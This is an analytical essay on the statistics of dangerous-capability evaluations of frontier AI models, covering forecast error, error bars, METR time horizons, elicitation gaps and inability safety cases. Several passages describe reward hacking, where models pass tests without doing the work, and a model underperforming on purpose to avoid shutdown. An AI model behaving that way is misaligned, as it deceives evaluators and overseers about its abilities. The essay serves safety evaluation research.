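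A careful forecast can fail quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the length of software task that AI would complete half the time at the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. If the original forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave that outcome about a 1% chance.

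The median was too low, but the narrow range was the more serious error for anyone estimating the probability of crossing a threshold. A developer with a danger threshold at 100 hours could have concluded from the January forecast that a crossing within the year was very unlikely.

Some forecasts of benchmark scores have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%, and that the forecasts for most other benchmarks were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This is a problem for the ransomware model because Cybench is one of its two inputs.

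Superforecasters did worst at predicting AI progress and best at predicting the laboratory trial, so no single group can be trusted for the whole chain. The errors may also be in opposite directions, since AI improved faster than most people expected, while the trial led forecasters to slightly lower their estimates of AI's practical danger. Two such errors would partly cancel in a harm estimate, but that can't be relied on.

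AI systems may be able to supply better forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as what an election result would do to the stock market, and risk models consist almost entirely of such questions.

The forecasting record is a good reason to widen the ranges around expert probabilities, and to be suspicious of any argument for release that depends on a forecast being right about a 1% tail. It isn't a reason for developers to ignore those probabilities, since any decision about safeguards implies an estimate of the probability of harm.

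### What a test of calibration would need

A calibration test checks whether events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. To test crossing probabilities this way, developers would have to record one for every model and threshold before release, and keep the threshold's wording fixed. Evaluators who didn't know the recorded probabilities would later retest every model, including those that had been cleared.

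They would also need many models. Suppose developers gave 50 models a crossing probability of 5% each. If that figure was right and the crossings were independent, six or more models would cross only about 4% of the time. If the real rate was 15%, six or more would cross about 78% of the time. So 50 models are roughly enough to expose an error of that size. Ten are too few, because even at the 15% rate, none of them would cross about a fifth of the time.

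Ordinary forecasting tournaments have the same problem, even though their questions resolve within months. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by 0.26 points per question over a season. That difference was far too small relative to the variation between questions to show which team was better.

Resolved crossings are much scarcer. Leading developers release few frontier models a year, and successive models from one company share the same testing methods, so ten such models provide less evidence than ten independent cases. Developers rarely publish a probability. Google DeepMind changed the wording of an alert threshold from one model to the next. Cotra doubts that METR can build enough long tasks to measure a 100-hour model, so some forecasts may never resolve.

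Checking estimates against actual harm is even harder. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The probability of ten years without an epidemic is 97% on the first estimate and 86% on the second, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to multiply the odds of the lower estimate against the higher one by 20. And if governments or developers act on the higher estimate, a decade without an epidemic may only mean that their precautions worked.

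Estimates for common harms are easier to check. The ransomware scenario implies 128 successful attacks a year even without AI, so a large increase should become visible within a few years. Murray and colleagues propose this kind of check. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses don't change, the analysts should re-examine their estimates. They would need better records than they have now, because victims often conceal attacks and almost nobody counts failed attempts.

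## How much error the score itself contains

All four views depend on how far a score might be from the truth. In the 20-of-50 example, measurement error hardly mattered, because only the elicitation gap pushed the crossing probability over the 5% limit. But the example assumed 50 unrelated tasks, a score near the middle of the scale and a perfect grader. Many tests of dangerous capabilities don't meet at least one of these assumptions, and measurement error alone can then change the decision.

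### The error bar on a success rate

A score is an estimate partly because the evaluator could have chosen other tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and works out how far the score is likely to be from the model's average over the whole pool. If the model attempts n tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error is

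√(p(1 − p) / n).

A model that solves 20 of 50 tasks scores 40%, with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 26% to 54%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

Repeating the same tasks also helps, but only up to a point. With K attempts per task,

variance of the score = (variance across tasks + variance across attempts / K) / n.

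The score's variance is the square of its standard error. Variance across tasks comes from the model being better at some tasks than others, and variance across attempts comes from its unpredictability on any one task. Repeating tasks reduces only the variance across attempts. In Miller's example, the model's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

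Repeating tasks may reduce error less for real models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, unlimited repeats would remove only a third of the variance in its score on these tasks.

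Miller also warns against two shortcuts. The first is treating the results of 100 tasks run five times each as 500 independent results. The second is lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In one of Miller's examples, lowering it triples the variance that repeated runs can't remove.

### Tasks that resemble each other

The formula for the standard error assumes that each task provides separate evidence. But tasks often share a text, a template or a piece of software, so a model that solves one is likely to solve the others. Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, compares every pair of tasks within such a group. The error increases if the model tends to do better than average on both tasks, or worse than average on both. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was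 1.34 points instead of 0.44. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction made little difference.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much score error increases when problems share templates, by drawing many small tests from a large set of school mathematics problems. When each test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When each test had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary confidence intervals stayed about as wide as before, so intervals labelled 95% contained the true score only about half the time.

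When tasks come in groups of m, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how alike a model's results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for variants of a mathematics template and about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. The table applies these values to the 20-of-50 example, with the 50 tasks in ten groups of five.

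| Relationship within each group | Standard error | Crossing probability from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks | 6.9 points | 0.2% |
| As alike as tasks from one software project | 7.4 points | 0.3% |
| As alike as variants of one template | 13.8 points | about 7% |
| Identical results | 15.5 points | about 10% |

A developer with a 5% limit would clear the model in the first two cases and have to act in the last two, before considering the elicitation gap.

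Developers can plan for this error. Qiu used ten earlier systems' results on a coding benchmark to predict how much the error would grow for 119 other systems if the tasks came from fewer projects. With two or more projects, the prediction was within 3% for the typical system. Widening the error intervals to correct for this was less reliable for mathematics scores that gave credit if any of 16 attempts succeeded. In the most concentrated test, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. This is a problem for safety tests, which often give credit for a single success.

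### Small tests and zero successes

The 1.96 in the usual interval comes from the bell curve, which averages follow only when there are enough independent results (the central limit theorem, or CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated models with known success rates, gave them tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time.

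They recommend either of two replacements. One is a Bayesian interval from the beta distribution with a uniform prior, which the second view used for the 20-of-50 example. The other is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It moves the centre towards 50% and can't go below 0% or above 100%.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
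|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | 26% to 54% | 28% to 54% | 28% to 54% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11% | 0.1% to 11% |

The choice of method hardly matters for a score of 20 out of 50. For 1 out of 10, the usual interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is well below that of the better methods. For 0 out of 30, it has no width, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. If a small test also has related questions, Miller's correction isn't enough. In simulations of such tests, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups of related questions gave accurate intervals.

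Developers use zero successes to argue that a model is safe. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 30 straight failures, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is 9.5%, because a model with that rate would fail all 30 trials 5% of the time. This limit is roughly 3/n. (The table has 11% because its intervals also allow for error in the other direction.) Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures, and 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

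Astra failed all seven of Irregular's "Elite" challenges. If those seven were a random sample, the result is compatible with Astra being able to solve about a third of all such challenges.

### When one success is enough

Even a precise average success rate can understate the risk from repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who tested the same model 30 times would still see no successes about a fifth of the time.

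To be 95% confident that an attacker with 50 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, an evaluator would need to see about 2,900 failures and no successes. For other numbers of attempts, the evaluator would need to see about 58 failures for each attempt the attacker gets, again with no successes.

This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A 5% average could also mean that the model always succeeds against one target in 20 and never against the others, in which case 50 attempts on a randomly chosen target are no better than one. Repeating the test on each target does little to narrow the error bar, but it lets the evaluator distinguish between these two cases.

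The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows why the number of attempts matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered this model so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. The institute ran the model on a cyber range, a practice network for staging attacks, and the model completed the range in at least one of ten attempts. If it succeeded exactly once, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 2% to 40%. That is very imprecise, but even at 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is about 64%. The estimate is therefore good enough to conclude that a patient attacker could probably complete this range with the model.

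For thresholds that concern reliable work, an average overstates a model's ability. If the steps of a project are independent, a model that gets each one right 97% of the time has an 86% chance of getting five in a row right, but only a 22% chance of getting 50 in a row right. If a threshold describes an AI system that can run a research project without supervision, the chance of getting through the whole project probably matters more than the success rate on single steps.

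The evaluator should report the number that matches the threshold's wording. If the threshold concerns an attacker who can retry freely, that number is the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts. If it concerns unsupervised work, the number is the chance of no serious failure.

### Errors in grading

Measurement error also includes mistakes by the grader. Suppose a grader accepts a share a of genuine successes and a share b of failures. A model with a true success rate of p then gets an average score of

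a × p + b × (1 − p).

Modest grading errors matter little for scores near the middle. If a is 95% and b is 5%, a score of 40% implies a true rate of about 39%. But when successes are rare, grading errors can determine the result. If the model can't do the task at all, a grader that wrongly accepts 2% of failures will still report at least one success in 30 attempts about 45% of the time. If the grader instead misses half of all successes, zero reported successes in 30 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%, twice the earlier bound. Running more tasks doesn't correct either kind of error.

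Models sometimes produce false successes by passing a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its test runs for this with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. They also check whether the model had a large enough computing allowance, since it may have failed only because it ran out partway.

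An automatic grader can also measure the wrong thing accurately. For example, a program might pass its tests even though nobody could maintain the code. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of grading it automatically.

### A real interval: Claude Mythos Preview

METR's time horizon measurements show how these errors combine. METR's current method differs from the one in its 2024 protocol. It takes about 230 tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve to the model's results:

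chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's length in human time, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR gets an interval for h by resampling the tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported an estimate of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a notice to its page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

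Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours. The estimate of 16 hours looks comfortably lower, but the interval includes 40. For a rough crossing probability, treat the interval as the middle 95% of a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its centre is the geometric mean of 8.5 and 55, about 21.6 hours, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is

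(ln 55 − ln 8.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.48.

The 40-hour cut-off is 1.29 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability that the horizon exceeds 40 hours is about 10%. If the distribution is instead centred on 16 hours and its upper end stretched to 55 hours, the probability is about 7%. Both figures treat a confidence interval as a posterior distribution, which it isn't, but they are good enough to show that this model shouldn't pass under a 5% limit.

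Even this wide interval leaves out some errors. METR treats its human completion times as exact, but its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that only 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. The longest times in a noisy set are usually overestimates, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. One attempted correction suggested reducing the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

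*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that uncertainty about human times makes the intervals 14% wider. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the successful times alone make tasks look too short. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

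| Change to the Mythos Preview estimate | Probability that the horizon is above 40 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Interval 14% wider | 13% |
| Horizon 30% shorter | 2% |
| Horizon 28% to 47% longer | 22% to 31% |
| Horizon 2.3 times as long | 68% |
| Horizon 2.3 times shorter | 0.1% |

The last two rows are extreme cases, and the effect would cancel if whoever chose the 40-hour cut-off had used the same faulty timings. But the middle rows reflect ordinary disagreements about analysis, and their probabilities fall on both sides of 5%, so measurement error alone is enough to leave the decision open for this model.

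The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, and changed them so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve decline slowly, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used more flexible curves and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

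### When a model outgrows the test

METR reported "at least" 16 hours because its tests were close to saturation. A perfect score sets only a lower bound on capability, just as zero successes set only an upper bound. If a model passes 30 of 30 tasks, its success rate on such tasks is probably above 90%, but the result doesn't show how much harder a task it could do. A developer who wants to show that a model is below a threshold needs an upper bound.

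Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software engineering tasks of more than 8 hours, and more of the long tasks had human times that were guessed instead of measured. With so few tasks, each one has a large effect on the estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the estimate fell from 12 hours to about 7, largely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on five of them.

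The same log-normal method would give Opus 4.6 about a 12% chance of a horizon above 40 hours, slightly more than Mythos Preview. The difference comes only from Opus 4.6's wider interval, so it isn't evidence that the older model is more capable. Saturation causes a similar problem in Epoch AI's Bayesian index, whose estimates are least certain for the strongest models.

The problem is worse for rare successes. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 70 minutes, 50% on tasks of 12 hours, and 5% on tasks of about 1,700 hours. None of the tasks METR used took longer than 30 hours, so the last figure is pure extrapolation. Yet success rates that low matter if an attacker can make 50 attempts.

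In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

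Such tasks extend the top of the scale, but they bring back the other errors. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether an evaluation is useful, and they may disagree. Very long tasks are also expensive to time, so evaluators will be tempted to guess how long they take.

### What would settle the question

Adding tasks is the main way to reduce the error in a score near the middle of the scale. To distinguish a model that solves 50% of tasks from one that solves 60%, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either model for the other, an evaluator needs about 265 unrelated tasks with one attempt each. With four attempts per task, about 130 tasks are enough if the success rates are spread as evenly as in Miller's example, or about 200 if they follow the pattern METR saw for GPT-5. If the tasks come in groups of five variants of one template, the evaluator needs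 more than 1,000 tasks with one attempt each.

Comparing a new model with one that the developer has already cleared takes fewer tasks if both models attempt the same ones, because the effect of task difficulty partly cancels out. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be on separate sets of tasks, by Miller's formula.

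If the threshold concerns an attacker who can keep trying, the evaluator should spend more of the budget on repeating tasks and report the results for each one. Thousands of attempts at a long attack may cost too much. If a smaller number produces no successes, the developer should state the highest success rate consistent with that result and how many attempts it expects an attacker to make.

For a 40-hour cut-off, though, no number of repeats on shorter tasks would be enough. Evaluators need tasks near and above 40 hours, including some that current models fail. Timing three people on each of 50 such tasks would take about 6,000 hours, or three working years for one person. At $150 an hour, that would cost $900,000, which is not much for a developer deciding whether to release its most capable model.

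## How far tests understate what a model can do

More tasks make a score more precise, but they don't show what the same model would do with better prompts, more computing time or further training. In the 20-of-50 example, an assumed elicitation gap of about 10 points raised the crossing probability from 0.2% to 18%. Researchers who retested the same models have measured gaps from zero to more than 50 points.

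### Why a model scores below its ability

One common reason tests understate what a model can do is a poor scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. A model can't attack a remote server if its scaffold doesn't let it connect to one.

Evaluators also limit computing time, usually by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write. A run that reaches the cap normally counts as a failure, even if the model was close to a solution.

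Further training can bring out abilities that prompts don't. Developers do a lot of this training before release, but someone with a good collection of worked examples can go further in one field. To do so, they need the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or a service that lets customers train a copy.

Refusals hide ability too, as they did on Astra's biology test, unless the evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses.

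A model might do badly on a test on purpose, for example to avoid being shut down. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) distinguishes this from "prosaic underelicitation", where the evaluators didn't try hard enough. Past retests show how much evaluators tend to miss through lack of effort, but they are a poor guide to a model that hides its ability, because it could underperform on the retest too.

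### Test day and the months afterwards

On the day of testing, a test understates what a model can do by the amount that the best methods then available would have added to its score. Users will find further gains while the model remains available. METR (2024) expected these gains to come from the developer's own work before the next round of tests, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they stole the weights.

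A threshold for misuse concerns what attackers could do with the model, so a release decision has to account for both how far the tests understated its abilities on test day and any later gains. If the developer will retest in six months and can withdraw the model, it needs to forecast six months of gains. If it publishes the weights, the forecast has no end date, because nobody can recall the copies. If the model is used only inside the company, the later gains that matter are mostly those staff could make before the next test, unless someone steals the weights.

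The threshold also determines how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation. Under one developer's policy, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, elicitation should match the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about. They gave this passage 75%, partly because it didn't specify those resources. Evaluators should use tools that novices can download for a threshold about novices, but months of expert work and perhaps private data for one about governments.

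### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results on techniques such as web browsing, step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of many answers. It converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced the same result. If a technique lets a model match one trained with five times as much compute, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while the extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Each figure applied only to particular benchmarks, and the techniques' combined effect was unclear.

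METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of the model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of them. After OpenAI's further training, it solved 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a second model could choose the best. The score rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

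METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR didn't have full access to the model's weights for training, so a well-equipped attacker might have improved it more. The jump from 5% to 30% mainly shows the risk of testing a model before it is finished.

### Retests with better scaffolds

Later work on cybersecurity found much larger gaps. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite a set of tests from Meta with reported success rates of 5% for one type of memory attack and 24% for a harder type. Google's Project Zero modified the scaffold and reached 100% and 76%.

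They also cite a rise from 40% to 92% on a set of hacking puzzles after five weeks of work. They attribute both scores to GPT-4o, but the 40% comes from a 2023 paper and GPT-4o came out in 2024. Some of the gain is probably due to a newer model, so the comparison is unsuitable for estimating an elicitation gap.

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research then invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions. For the first, they chose puzzles so that their own agent would solve about half, by their estimate. It solved 14 of 20, and four other agents each solved 19. One of those four teams had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, but another reached the same score after 17 hours. The prize money was $7,500. In the second competition, the best agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles, and Palisade's three agents each solved between two and five. About two-thirds of the puzzles required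 connecting to another machine, which Palisade's scaffolds weren't designed to handle.

The teams could use different models, so these differences don't cleanly measure the gap either. But they show how easily a competent evaluator can overlook something basic.

Well-known specialised scaffolds don't always outperform general ones. METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds on software tasks with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with Claude Code as with METR's scaffold, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with Codex, though the difference wasn't significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The comparison may understate how much the two tools help, because METR's versions were somewhat rough and people normally use the tools interactively.

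### Retests with more computing time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most systematic retests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. They ran each task five times telling the model whether each answer was right, and five times telling it only that its answer had been saved.

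The table gives average gains in percentage points. Gains from more tokens are measured from the upper end of the token budgets that published evaluations typically use, and gains from repeated answers are measured from the model's first answer. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain from more tokens | Gain from repeated answers |
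|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from repeated answers are somewhat overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points if the model learned whether it was right and 9 if it didn't. An attacker breaking into a server quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked, but someone growing a virus may wait weeks, so for a biological threshold the gain with feedback would overstate the gap between a model's test score and what it can do.

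In cybersecurity tests, models did better with larger token budgets. All ten models AISI tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which even a poor attacker could afford. On simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that multiplying the budget by the same factor added a similar amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off.

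A fixed token budget affects long tasks the most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model finished a 20-hour simulated attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. A developer with a 10-hour threshold could therefore have placed the same models above or below it through its choice of budget.

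AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. An elicitation gap measured on last year's models may therefore understate the gap for this year's.

### What academic papers leave out

Evaluations in the academic literature are even harder to interpret. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested AI on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among papers with accessible full text that covered models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether that mode was on. For models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Only about 1% reported every setting that applied.

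One study found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap reflects how old or cheap the tested models were, so it can't be used to estimate what better elicitation would add. It also relies on guessed test dates for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

An illustration in the audit has a similar problem. In it, a model's score on a software benchmark falls from 80.8% to 9.9% as an evaluator makes nine settings worse. But several of the steps also switch to an older model, and the sizes of six of the nine drops are interpolated guesses, so the eightfold difference between the scores isn't a reliable estimate of the elicitation gap.

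### From retests to a distribution

To calculate a crossing probability, the evaluator needs a range of plausible gaps between what a model scored and what it can do, with a probability for each. Two researchers, Eli and Joel, made an early attempt to forecast gains from better elicitation and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork. Retests now provide some data. The evaluator can compare each model's first published score with its best later score on the same tasks, and see how the gains vary.

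Percentage points are a bad unit for these gains. Project Zero raised the success rate from 24% to 76%, a gain of 52 points, but a model that starts at 60% can't gain 52 points. Odds avoid this problem. For a success rate p, the odds are p / (1 − p), so 24% has odds of 0.32 and 76% has odds of 3.2. Project Zero multiplied the odds by about 10.

| First score | Adding 52 points | Multiplying the odds by 10 |
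|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 17% |
| 24% | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 112% | 94% |
| 95% | 147% | 99.5% |

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds then becomes adding a fixed amount. If g is the elicitation gap in log-odds, a model with a test score of p has crossed a threshold at t when

ln(p / (1 − p)) + g ≥ ln(t / (1 − t)).

The next table puts seven of the gains above on this scale. The five benchmark rows are averages over McFadyen and colleagues' six models, reconstructed from the published gains.

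| Retest | First score | Later score | Odds multiplied by | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, repeated answers | 58% | 64% | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, METR's improved scaffold | 30% | 38% | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| TerminalBench, repeated answers | 55% | 65% | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| HealthBench, repeated answers | 35% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, repeated answers | 53% | 68% | 1.8 | 0.61 |
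| Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers | 24% | 42% | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Memory attacks, Project Zero's scaffold | 24% | 76% | 10 | 2.31 |

Suppose a new model scores 30% on a long and precise test, and the cut-off is 60%. To reach the cut-off, better elicitation would have to multiply the model's odds of success by 3.5, a gain of 1.25 in log-odds. The seven gains have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.70. A bell curve with those values gives a probability of about 24% that the model would cross the cut-off.

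If the evaluator didn't know about Project Zero, the remaining six gains would have a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.19, and the estimated crossing probability would fall to about 1 in 20,000. Project Zero's gain is more than nine standard deviations above that mean. So a distribution that fits six retests well can fail completely on a seventh that involves a different kind of task and a different kind of improvement.

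The evaluator should therefore widen the distribution when a test is unlike those in the data. With the same mean of 0.51 but a standard deviation of 0.8, the crossing probability is about 18%. The 0.8 is a judgment, but the evaluator can check it by fitting the distribution to some models and predicting the gains of others. The models held back should be the newest, since they seem to gain the most from extra computing time. If the evaluator predicts 90% ranges for 20 such models, about two should fall outside. Five or more would fall outside only 4% of the time if the ranges covered 90% of cases, but 76% of the time if they covered only 70%.

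Seven gains are far too few for a real decision, and five of them come from one study. People are also more likely to publish a large improvement than a failed attempt at one. The best of many later scores is partly due to luck, so someone should rerun the winning set-up on fresh tasks before its gain is added to the data.

A score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so Project Zero's other result, a rise from 5% to 100%, can't go into the table. The usual solution is to fit a statistical model directly to the numbers of successes and failures.

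### Can a failed test prove anything?

The strongest sceptical argument is that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a server can clearly do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different scaffold, more time or a prompt the evaluators never thought of. On this view, every score is a lower bound, and a low probability of crossing the threshold must come from what the evaluator believed before the test.

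Bayes' rule shows how much of this is right. Let u be the probability that a model above the threshold would still get a low score because of poor elicitation, and assume that a model below the threshold always gets one. After a low score,

odds of a crossing = odds before the test × u.

| Crossing probability before the test | u = 50% | u = 20% | u = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 2% |
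| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

If evaluators know nothing about u, the chance that a test misses a model above the threshold, then u could be close to 100%. A low score would then be almost no evidence that the model is below the threshold. Evaluators can't estimate u from the score alone, so they need other evidence. For example, if retesting showed that 50 models were above a threshold, and the original tests had missed ten of them, 20% would be a reasonable estimate of u.

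Evaluators can also choose tasks that make u small. A rule-out test uses a task much easier than the dangerous act, one that any model capable of the act should manage. Failing it is better evidence of inability than failing at a long attack, which could go wrong in many ways.

### The argument from inability

Goemans and colleagues, from GovAI and the UK's AISI, describe how a developer could argue that a model can't do serious harm in cyberspace by breaking that conclusion into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. In their example, the developer claims that the model can't raise a novice to the level of an apprentice hacker. The developer supports this with low scores on tasks in finding and exploiting security flaws, and with evidence that those tasks predict real ability and that the evaluators got as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could.

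The last piece of evidence answers sceptics. To account for the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep improving prompts, scaffolds and training until they see no avoidable failures and further work adds little. They should also check public leaderboards for techniques they have missed and let independent reviewers read the transcripts. The template starts with the easiest routes to harm, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

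This is a good way to argue for a low u, but it doesn't remove the problem. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret, and that a government may have better training data than any evaluator. For both problems they suggest a more cautious threshold, which again means relying on the safety margin. They leave open the problem that training can fail to bring out an ability if the examples don't suit the model. They also simply assume that ordinary lack of effort and deliberate underperformance cover all the important ways to miss an ability.

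The theory about easy routes is also doubtful. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A model with such uneven abilities may have a hard skill but lack an easier one.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in future. If an argument needs six independent claims and each is 95% likely to hold, there is only a 74% chance that all six hold. This doesn't imply a 26% chance of crossing the threshold, because the model might still be safe if a claim fails. But an argument that sounds convincing at every step can still leave a substantial chance of crossing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketches an inability argument, but declines to claim that such an argument would be sound even for near-term systems.

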